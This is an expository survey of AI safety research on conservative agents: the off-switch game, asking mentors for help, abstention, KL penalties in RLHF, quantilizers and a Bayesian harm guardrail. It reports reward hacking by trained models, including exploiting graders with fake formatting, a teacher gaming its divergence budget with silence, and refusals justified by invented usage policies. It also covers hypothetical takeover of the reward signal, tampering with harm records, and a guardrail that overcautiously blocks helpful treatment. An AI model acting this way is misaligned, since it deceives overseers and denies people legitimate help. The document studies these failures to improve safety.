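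Shah's worry is consistent with the proof that deferral dies out, because the proof holds only in the limit and sets no bound on how long that takes. An agent could defer at nearly every step for a thousand years and the proof would still hold. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for agents in such general environments, and they cannot compute their agent's policy except in very simple cases.

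Cohen's best reply is that a much lower β might prevent the disasters that matter most. He imagines an agent that is unsure whether its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys are pressed on a certain keyboard. An agent that believed the second hypothesis might seize control of the keyboard. A pessimist that still took the first seriously would expect a takeover to leave the operators dissatisfied, so it would prefer to satisfy them and let them press the keys. This seems plausible, because the first hypothesis is a natural one and the agent probably gives it a fair amount of weight. The argument helps less with harms that only a strange and improbable world-model would predict.

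A reader of the forum version of *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* raised a different objection, that the agent is an odd kind of conservative if even extreme circumstances cannot lead it to take extreme action. The mentor can still take such action, but only if present.

### The off-switch game

A simpler model explains why an agent might want to defer even without pessimism. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), a robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot does not know U, the value of its action to the human. Being switched off has a value of zero.

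If the human knows U and chooses rationally, she lets the robot act when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0). Suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with 60 per cent probability and −10 otherwise. On average, acting is worth 2, switching off 0, and waiting 6.

The advantage of waiting depends on how uncertain the robot is and how reliable the human is. If she makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth 6 − 10q, which is better than acting when q is below 40 per cent. If the robot is instead 95 per cent sure that U is +10, acting is worth 9, and waiting is better only if she errs less than 5 per cent of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches the same general conclusion.

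A robot that knows something the human doesn't may do better by not always asking her, even if she is rational. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant has code to delete some files. The user knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows which of the two the code is for. Suppose the old code is worth 3 on the old system and −2 on the new one, and the new code is worth −5 on the old system and 6 on the new one, with all four combinations equally likely. If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. She does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, she can infer which code it has, and the average rises to 1.75. The average would be higher again if the assistant could tell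 her which code it had.

Scoring the off state at zero is reasonable for a program that deletes files, but wrong for a robot halfway through lifting a patient, because switching it off would drop the patient. Deferring to the human can still work if she understands the danger, since she will then compare letting the robot act with what would really happen if she switched it off. But the robot may switch itself off if it wrongly scores the off state at zero, and the human may switch it off if she thinks that is safe.

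### When waiting has a cost

The basic off-switch game also assumes that getting the human's answer has no downside. In the hallway example, the person spends longer on a cold floor while the agent waits.

Suppose the robot could help the man to his feet. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that this would go well, scoring 30 points, and a 30 per cent chance that it would worsen an injury, scoring −40. Helping him at once is worth 9 points on average. If the nurse can tell whether lifting him would worsen an injury, and takes over for a score of 0 when it would, asking her first is worth 21 points on average, 12 more than acting alone.

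If each minute on the floor costs 1 point, the robot should ask if it expects an answer within 12 minutes. In general, with a cost of k per minute and a wait of t minutes, asking is worthwhile if

k × t < E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot usually won't know t. Suppose it thinks the nurse is 90 per cent likely to be on duty, and that a nurse on duty has a 20 per cent chance of answering in any given minute. Each minute of waiting loses 1 point. At first, another minute has an 18 per cent chance of bringing an answer, for an expected gain of about 2.2 points. Every silent minute makes it more likely that she is away, and after 12 of them the chance that she is on duty has fallen to about 38 per cent. The expected gain from another minute is then only about 0.9 points, less than the point it loses, so the robot should stop waiting and act.

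If the designers had set no penalty for waiting, another minute would always seem worthwhile and the robot would wait all night. It would also wait all night if they had set the penalty correctly but assumed the nurse was certainly on duty, because the next minute would always seem worth 2.4 points.

Lifting the man is still not safe, because the robot has a 30 per cent chance of hurting him. A good designer would give it something better to do when nobody answers. Plaut acknowledges that human responses may be slow, and says that an agent should act cautiously until help arrives, by doing nothing or following a fallback policy. The helper may also be overloaded, and is likely to be slowest when many machines need help at once.

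### Heaven or Hell

In Plaut's example, known as the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one good forever and the other worthless forever. The problem shows why an agent needs some safe source of information. Plaut and colleagues write that researchers get around it by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, giving it enough knowledge in advance to avoid disaster, or letting it ask for help.

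*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the payoff in each round as the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is much more demanding than achieving a high average payoff. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in each round has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

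The agent never observes the payoffs. It learns only by asking the mentor, who shows it what to do. To apply the answers to new situations, it assumes local generalisation: an action the mentor would choose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and any loss of safety grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two.

They first prove that if nothing limits how complicated the mentor's policy can be, then in the worst case the agent either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn by standard methods in a world without catastrophes, an algorithm can avoid both problems. As the number of rounds grows, its total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks both approach zero.

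The 2025 paper extends this to an agent that must also earn reward, in a world where actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. It compares the agent with a mentor who makes all the decisions from the start, so an agent that enters Hell gets no credit for doing as well as anyone could there. The agent's average loss per step and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero under similar assumptions. Plaut and colleagues think this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward while becoming self-sufficient in such a setting.

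The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. The exponent in the regret bound is (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average loss takes about four million times as many steps.

Local generalisation is also a strong assumption. Plaut gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the assumption fails for an agent that compares the spots only by size. He replies that the spots would count as dissimilar under a better description, which is true, but somebody or something has to find that description.

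### Learning without a mentor

Plaut says the whole framework "falls apart if no mentor is available". Liaw and Plaut's *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) therefore replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. In each round, the agent faces a situation and either commits to a policy it learned in training or abstains. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Abstaining always earns 0, as in some other work on abstention, such as Pasteris, Rumi and colleagues' *Bandits with Abstention under Expert Advice* (2024).

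The agent can measure each situation's distance from a fully familiar one, where committing is known to be beneficial. The reward for committing changes by at most L points per unit of distance.

Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary but not always sufficient. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can explore safely, so the agent should always abstain, even though it may miss a gain in every round.

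Between these extremes, their algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situation and abstains outside it. It divides the inside into small cells and commits in each until it has enough evidence that committing there does harm. Errors inside the boundary are limited because rewards change gradually. The boundary's distance from the familiar situation grows only logarithmically with the planned number of rounds, so it is about 7 units for 1,000 rounds and 14 for a million. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the average regret per round goes to zero.

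In the model, abstaining outside the boundary is acceptable because the agent loses at most 1 if it should have committed, but may lose everything if it commits wrongly.

### If abstaining does harm

A known, constant penalty for abstaining changes little, as long as the designer includes it. If abstaining always loses 3 points, the designer can add 3 to every score, which returns abstaining to zero, and the same reasoning applies.

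If abstaining does a constant but unknown amount of harm, the agent may still be able to learn that amount, provided it can observe what happens when it abstains. It would then compare its estimated reward for committing with its estimated reward for abstaining, rather than with zero. As long as the harm has a known limit, so does the loss from each mistaken abstention, so a version of the guarantee probably still holds.

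The guarantee breaks if the harm from abstaining can also grow without limit as situations become less familiar. Suppose a situation beyond the boundary is at distance d. In one possible world, committing scores 0 and abstaining scores −Ld. In the other, the scores are reversed. The agent may have learned nothing inside the boundary that distinguishes the two worlds. If they are equally likely, either choice has an expected loss of Ld/2, which grows without limit as d increases. This is the Heaven or Hell problem again, with abstaining as one of the two doors.

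Learning could still work near the familiar situation, because neither action can do very much harm there. But the agent loses its protection in distant situations, where the designers meant abstention to help. The car on the bend has this problem if abstaining means letting go of the wheel.

The theorem is sound if the fallback is safe, as Plaut intends it to be. A mentor and a safe fallback can each make up for the lack of the other, but the robot in the hallway has neither if the nurse does not answer.

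### Knowing when to ask

An agent with a mentor still has to notice when it needs help. Researchers have tested this in CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In the version described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level in training but can be anywhere in the tests. The trained agent often runs past the coin to the end.

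In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask a mentor for help. The mentor was a second agent, trained with the coin in random places, that chose the next move whenever the first agent asked. The researchers ran each experiment on 1,000 levels.

Five of the methods had the agent ask for help when it was unsure about its next move, for example when its most likely move had a low probability. With all five, the agent collected more reward than it did alone, even when it asked very rarely. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of the level, which was the real sign that something had changed.

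The researchers then tried an anomaly detector, which flags images unlike those seen in training. They applied it both to the raw image and to the agent's internal representation of it. Both versions did better than the five methods based on the agent's uncertainty, but only about as well as asking for help at random moments. Random asking also clearly beat those five, probably because it brought in the mentor earlier in the level.

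To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. Both did far better than the other methods. The one given the raw image asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin visible and 13.4 per cent without it, mostly near ledges. The researchers concluded that the agent's internal representation did not include the coin. The agent could succeed in training without noticing the coin, so no measure of its own uncertainty could detect that the coin had moved.

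The experiment tested one small agent in one game, and larger systems may represent more of their surroundings. But the theorems about asking for help assume the agent can measure unfamiliarity correctly, which this agent could not do. The experiment also ignored the burden of asking, and the mentor always answered immediately.

Plaut reports a later version of the experiment, from 2026, in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Two of the more sophisticated detection methods still did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to ask. One of the two best methods had a fixed chance of asking at every step, so the longer the agent went without finishing, the more likely it was to have asked. Plaut notes that this works only because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, and suggests changing the game so that the agent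 dies if it reaches the wrong goal.

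## Staying close to a trusted policy that was misjudged

A company that trains a language model cannot ask a mentor about every answer the model gives. The most common conservative method in this field is to penalise the model for behaving differently from the model it started as. The penalty often works on familiar tasks, but it relies on the starting model being safe. If the starting model learned by imitating people, it may do things in new situations that those people would never do.

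### A penalty for straying

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a language model to earn high scores from a reward model. If only the score counts, the language model may learn answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore typically subtract a penalty, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives in this form:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

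Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Suppose the starting model answers a question honestly 99 per cent of the time and with flattery 1 per cent of the time. A model that flatters half the time has a divergence from the starting model of 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01), or about 1.6 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A model that always flatters has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, and one that behaves exactly like the starting model has a divergence of zero.

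The policy that maximises the penalised reward has a simple form:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the reward model wrongly scores flattery 5 points above honesty, the best policy flatters 11 per cent of the time when β is 2, 60 per cent when β is 1, and 99.6 per cent when β is ½.

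The penalty works like the impact penalties that compare an agent's effects with those of doing nothing, except that its baseline is the starting model's behavior. As β grows, the trained model returns to the starting model, so a developer who distrusts the reward has to trust the starting model more. Staying close to the starting model is useful because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the penalty keeps the language model near the kind of answers the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. The penalty also forbids any answer to which the starting model gives zero probability, since the divergence would be infinite, but language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero.

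The penalty also can't correct the reward where the starting model has no preference. *GARDO* (2025), a method for training diffusion models, makes the point that if two outputs are equally likely under the starting model, their relative probability after training depends only on the reward, including any errors in it. If honesty and flattery had been equally likely at the start, the 5-point error would have produced flattery 99.3 per cent of the time at a β of 1.

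### Imitators in new situations

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied the case where the starting model is a learned imitation of people its developers trust. Training makes the people's divergence from the imitator small, and the penalty limits the new policy's divergence from the imitator. Even if both are small, the new policy's divergence from the people can be infinite.

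For example, suppose the people never take a certain action and the imitator takes it 1 per cent of the time. The people's divergence from the imitator is 0.01 nats. A new policy that also takes the action 1 per cent of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people. If the new policy is allowed a divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator, it can take the action every time.

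An imitator has good reason to assign some probability to actions that people would never take, because it has seen only part of their behaviour and can't rule much out in a new situation. Cohen and colleagues formalised this with an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every program that could have produced the behaviour it has seen. Each program's prior probability halves with every extra bit of length, so the imitator favours simple explanations.

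Any program that predicts the trusted people well can be altered so that, once a certain event has happened, it stops behaving like them and does whatever earns the most reward. As in the proof about the pessimistic agent, no data can distinguish the altered copy from the original until the event happens. In that proof the copy made the agent careful, but here it can let the agent seek reward in ways the trusted people would not. If the added instruction takes 30 bits, the altered program has about a billionth of the original's probability.

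Samples of this imitator's behaviour would almost never include the switch, but an agent trained to maximise reward can seek it out. The divergence is at most about 21 nats, the natural logarithm of a billion, and the agent incurs it only once. After a few strange actions, the imitator assigns most of its probability to the altered program, so it predicts more strange actions and they add little to the divergence. At a β of 10, the whole penalty would be about 208 points, which an agent gaining one extra point per step would recover in about 208 steps.

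The theorem generalises this. When something happens for the first time, there is a policy that earns almost the maximum reward from then on while keeping its divergence from the imitator within a fixed limit. That limit depends on the length of the program needed to describe the event, the reward and another number related to the imitator's predictions. It does not depend on how long the agent acts or how safely the trusted people behaved.

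More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have yet to occur. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving. For the home-care robot, "the patient is on the floor and the nurse has not answered" might be such an event.

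The result concerns near-maximal reward, so it matters most if earning that much reward is itself dangerous. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could take control of its own reward signal. The theorem also uses an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and it shows only that a suitable policy exists, which a real training process may not find. The limit on divergence could be loose too, because even a short program that searches for good policies might take hundreds of bits, and 500 bits would put the limit at about 350 nats. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that a budget of 20 nats is unsafe.

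Other measures of distance can be worse than KL, which at least rules out actions that the baseline would never take. Cohen and colleagues show that if the designer instead limits the total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward. This holds even if the baseline copies the trusted people perfectly.

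### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues then tested whether a real language model has the same kind of weakness. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, played the student and also served as the teacher's baseline. A second program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

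The researchers first tried an ordinary penalty but could not find a good strength for it. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible by comparison, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned. They instead gave the agent a strict divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

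With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. This led the student to say nothing too, and the scoring program rated an empty reply as neutral, which was worth half a point. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent used little more of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty exchanges into the transcript. With 10 nats, it could not reliably stay silent, but it still used nearly all of its budget trying.

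A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the baseline does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who wrote "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, Mixtral was far more likely to behave this way than the people it learned from.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, compared pairs of transcripts and picked the untrained baseline over the 20-nat teacher 88.7 per cent of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 84.7 per cent. It picked the 10-nat teacher over the 20-nat one in 82.3 per cent of pairs, so a tighter budget did help.

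Making the conversations longer without raising the budget lowered the average divergence per token, but the 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often. A lower average therefore may not mean that a teacher is closer to the baseline. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence, since an agent can permanently leave the baseline's normal behaviour with only a small total divergence.

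The silent teacher is bad at its job but not dangerous, and the researchers chose a reward that they did not want maximised. They acknowledge that they did not confirm the theorem's claim that near-optimal behaviour is usually simple. The experiment supports the rest of the argument, because the agent found a simple habit that the imitator had not ruled out and kept to it with little penalty for departing from the imitator. It is also another case of a badly placed zero, since giving half a point for an empty reply made silence a safe source of reward.

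### Quantilizers

A KL penalty sets no fixed limit on how much more likely a bad answer can become. If the reward model overrates the answer enough, the trained model will give it almost every time. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule with a fixed limit, called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely they are. It ranks them by expected reward and picks at random from the best fraction q.

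In the flattery example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the best-scoring tenth of the starting model's answers. Flattery makes up 1 per cent of all the answers and so 10 per cent of that tenth. The quantilizer therefore flatters 10 per cent of the time, whether the reward model overrates flattery by 5 points or 5 million.

The general limit follows from the definition. Write D(a) for the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards all but a share q of the distribution and divides what remains by q, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely:

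Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the reward fails to count, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all the actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of sampling from the base distribution. Taylor also proved that, for a given limit on how much more likely any action may become, no other rule earns more expected reward. The designer only needs to know that sampling from the base distribution does little harm on average, not which actions are harmful.

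That last condition is demanding. Suppose the home-care robot's base distribution comes from records of how carers respond to a fall.

| Carers' behaviour | Average harm | Limit at q = 0.1 | Limit at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 response in 1,000 does 40 points of harm | 0.04 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 1 response in 5 does 40 points of harm | 8 | 80 | 800 |
| 1 response in a million does 1,000,000 points of harm | 1 | 10 | 100 |

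The limit is useful in the first row. For the second row, suppose the carers often pull patients up by the arms. The worst possible harm is 40 points, so a limit of 80 rules nothing out. If getting patients off the floor quickly earns a higher reward, pulling them up may fill the whole top tenth, and the robot will do it every time.

The third row includes a rare disaster that is not apparent from the average. With q at 0.01, the chance of disaster per decision can rise from one in a million to one in 10,000. Over 10,000 decisions, the chance of at least one disaster can then rise from about 1 per cent to about 63 per cent. MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent makes ten choices in a row, each with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to ten billion times as likely as in the base distribution.

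The limit also fails if actions can have hidden benefits as well as harms. Suppose 1 per cent of actions do 100 points of hidden harm and another 1 per cent do 100 points of hidden good. The average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might pick only the harmful actions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in either direction, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

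Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the real goal. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer was assumed not to want. Agents that maximised the stated reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizers did clearly better in the hopping task, with q at 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied.

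Carey's quantilizers learned from recorded demonstrations because the base distribution was not available. A quantilizer for general tasks would probably need a learned imitator too. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling many answers from a language model trained on human text and returning the best. Its author worries that with a smaller q, the chosen answer is more likely to come from something the model can imitate but that no good person resembles. The guarantee would still hold, but only relative to the imitator. If the imitator gives a one-in-a-million chance to an act that people would never commit, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 can raise that chance to one in a thousand.

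### How penalties perform in practice

The best defence of KL penalties is that they often improve results on the tasks developers use them for. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares them with training without any penalty and with gradient regularisation. This newer method favours solutions where small changes to the model's parameters barely change its reward, and it does not need to keep the model near its starting point.

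| Task and model size | Starting model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, 3 billion parameters | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| School maths marked by a rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| School maths marked by a language model, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The first row shows how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer, and the other two show accuracy. In the last row, training without a KL penalty almost destroyed the model's ability to do the maths, and adding the penalty prevented this collapse. In a similar run without the penalty, a smaller model filled its answers with brackets and invented formatting tags that fooled the marker.

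When a fixed rule checked the answers, the smaller model did worse with the penalty than without it. Such a rule is harder to exploit, so the penalty was less necessary and kept the model from learning some of what it could have. Ackermann and colleagues report that several recent projects have dropped the penalty for such tasks, though others keep it for stability.

Some researchers also leave out the KL penalty when a language model grades the answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models against smaller judges and checked them with a stronger one. They used no KL penalty by default because they had not found that it improved performance. Some of their models learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then praise the refusal. These answers looked cautious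 but were exploits that worked even on the stronger judge.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a case where the penalty kept a fault that training would have reduced. The reward accepted both correct answers and answers that exploited it, and in one setting ordinary training shifted the model towards the correct ones. Raising β to 0.3 undid this shift and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. The penalty holds the model to the starting model's mixture of good and bad answers, which helps only if training would lead to a worse mixture.

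Developers can also move the baseline by periodically replacing the starting model in the penalty with the current one, a method called reference resets. In tests by Ackermann and colleagues, this raised a small model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent on a summarising task. But they also show that the best policy after i rounds is the same as if the original penalty had been i times weaker. After ten rounds, the original model has little influence on the result, and the baseline is a model whose behaviour nobody chose to trust in advance.

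Gradient regularisation doesn't require choosing a baseline, but Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour a wrong answer if the reward stays high across a broad region of wrong answers. All their tests used small models and held-out questions of the same kind as the training questions. The results are good evidence that KL penalties and their alternatives can help on familiar tasks, but they don't cover the new situations that the theorem is about.

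### Asking when the imitator is unsure

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability.

Suppose the home-care robot has two equally plausible models of what the nurse would do about the fallen man. The first gives a 70 per cent chance that she would lift him and a 30 per cent chance that she would call an ambulance. The second gives a 100 per cent chance that she would call. An ordinary imitator averages the two and gives lifting 35 per cent, so an agent that always lifted him would diverge from it by only about 1 nat. The pessimistic imitator gives lifting zero, so no finite divergence budget would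 allow the agent to lift him. It gives calling 30 per cent and leaves 70 per cent for asking.

If the true model of the nurse is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than she would. A policy within a given divergence of the imitator is therefore also within that divergence of the nurse, a guarantee the ordinary imitator lacked. An earlier result shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time, so requests become rare. They may do so slowly, since an agent that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would meet this condition and still ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

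No one has built a practical version. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the set of plausible ones, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers all the important possibilities. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour may limit what a very capable agent could achieve.

The repair makes the agent follow the trusted person, including that person's mistakes. If the nurse would also have missed the broken hip and lifted the man, the robot may lift him too. And if the second model had predicted that she would leave him where he was, the two models would have no action in common, so every action would have a probability of zero. The robot could then only ask for help, even if nobody was there to answer.

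## A guardrail that blocks actions that may be harmful

A guardrail leaves the agent unchanged and checks each action before it happens, whereas a pessimistic imitator has caution built in. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if some plausible theory of the world gives it a probability of harm above a threshold C. But the guardrail does not check what happens if the agent does nothing, which may be worse.

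### Searching for a plausible theory of harm

Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to consulting a committee. One member has the correct theory of the world, but nobody knows which. If the members vote, the others can outnumber the one who correctly predicts harm. If the chair instead acts on the highest risk that any member predicts, the true risk can't be higher than that.

A computer can consider far more theories than a committee has members, and some of them will be absurd, so the guardrail has to leave out the implausible ones. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it ranks them by their probability given the data D. A theory τ counts as plausible if

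P(τ | D) ≥ α × (total probability of τ and every theory ranked above it)

The designer sets α between 0 and 1. At 1, only the most probable theory counts as plausible, and lowering α includes more theories. The guardrail then takes the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory assigns to the action.

Suppose the home-care robot proposes to give the old man a new painkiller, and C is 1 per cent.

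| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| He tolerates it normally | 60% | 0.1% |
| It reacts mildly with his other pills | 35% | 0.5% |
| He is allergic to it | 5% | 10% |

With α at 0.1, the allergy doesn't count as plausible, so the highest risk is 0.5 per cent and the robot may go ahead. With α at 0.01, the allergy counts, so the highest risk is 10 per cent and the guardrail blocks the painkiller. A guardrail that used the average risk over all three theories, about 0.7 per cent, would allow it.

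The guarantee depends on the true theory τ* staying in the plausible set. An agent's own choices affect what it observes, so the data may never single out the truth. But Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of the true theory is unlikely to fall very far. The chance that it ever drops below δ times its prior value is at most δ. So if α is less than δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action a,

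P(harm | a, τ*) ≤ max over plausible τ of P(harm | a, τ)

If the true theory has a prior of 1 per cent and the designer wants the bound to hold with 95 per cent probability, α must be below 0.0005.

If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the guardrail can use a simpler rule and pick the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. After enough data, the true theory is the most probable, so the guardrail will pick a different theory only if that theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one. The proof does not establish how much data is enough.

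The method can also guard against an agent that tampers with records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts actual harm and another predicts recorded harm. The two make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so evidence can't separate them, and a small enough α probably keeps both in the set. If the first theory treats tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

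Nobody has to write a safety rule for the system, but it needs data that carry information about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave producing such data to later work. They treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, so a rash and a death count equally unless the designer defines the event more narrowly.

### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested the guardrail in a simple game. At each of up to 25 steps, an agent picks one of ten options. Each option has some of ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features add a point to the option's average reward. Actual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a limit, an explosion ends the episode, which the researchers count as a death. They set the limit at roughly the average reward of the best option in a typical game, so pursuing high rewards conflicts with staying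 safe.

Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory. The agent starts by treating all of them as equally likely and updates their probabilities after each reward. It chooses options at random, favoring those with higher expected reward. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail. They compared the α rule with the simpler rule for independent data, a guardrail that used the average risk, and one that was given the true theory.

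With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. The extra risk increased the reward up to a point, but when C was 0.1 and α was high, early deaths began to reduce it. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, even at the larger values of C, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At intermediate values of α, the α rule performed much like the average-risk guardrail, sometimes slightly better or worse. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the α rule with a low α.

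The choice of C mattered even when the guardrail had perfect knowledge. The cheating guardrail nearly eliminated deaths when C was small, but the agent often died when C was 0.1. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk of death at each of 25 steps has about a 93 per cent chance of dying.

A low α blocks so much because it lets in very pessimistic theories. At the first step, all 1,024 theories are equally likely, and any α low enough for the guarantee admits every one of them, including the theory that all ten features give rewards. Under that theory, an option with four features gives 4 points on average. The limit is about 4.1, so the option would explode about 45 per cent of the time. If only two of its features actually give rewards, the risk is about 2 per cent, but the guardrail still blocks the option. If it blocks all ten options, the episode ends, and the agent never collects the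 rewards that would have shown the pessimistic theory to be wrong.

Ending an episode this way doesn't count as a death, so the experiment measured the reward lost to caution but could not have detected any harm from stopping.

In a further test, an agent chose actions at random with the guardrail and the explosions switched off, and the researchers compared the α rule's estimates with the true risks. The estimates were too high much more often than the theorem guarantees, especially at larger values of α. (With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001.) But when α was large, the rule usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 50 per cent, and its overestimates were mostly for less risky actions. A designer who only counted how often the bound held could therefore miss its failures on the actions that most needed blocking.

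### Blocking is also a choice

Now suppose the old man has a chest infection and the robot proposes to give him an antibiotic. The drug has a 2 per cent risk of causing serious harm, but going without it has a 10 per cent risk. The guardrail's threshold is 1 per cent, so it blocks the antibiotic. Among 1,000 such patients, blocking it would lead to about 100 cases of serious harm instead of 20.

The guardrail has estimated the drug's risk perfectly, but it makes the wrong decision because it never compares that risk with the risk of leaving the patient untreated. Better estimates would therefore not help him. Bengio and colleagues list a different kind of overcaution as an open problem, in which some simple theory might keep predicting harm from harmless actions however much data the system has. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help with that.

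Changing the threshold would not solve the problem in general either. Raising C to 5 per cent lets the antibiotic through, but it also lets through a drug with a 4 per cent risk when the patient is healthy. Lowering α makes the problem worse, because it can only raise the estimated risk of acting. If the null action can do harm, a test that applies only to other actions is biased towards the null action, and making the test stricter increases the bias.

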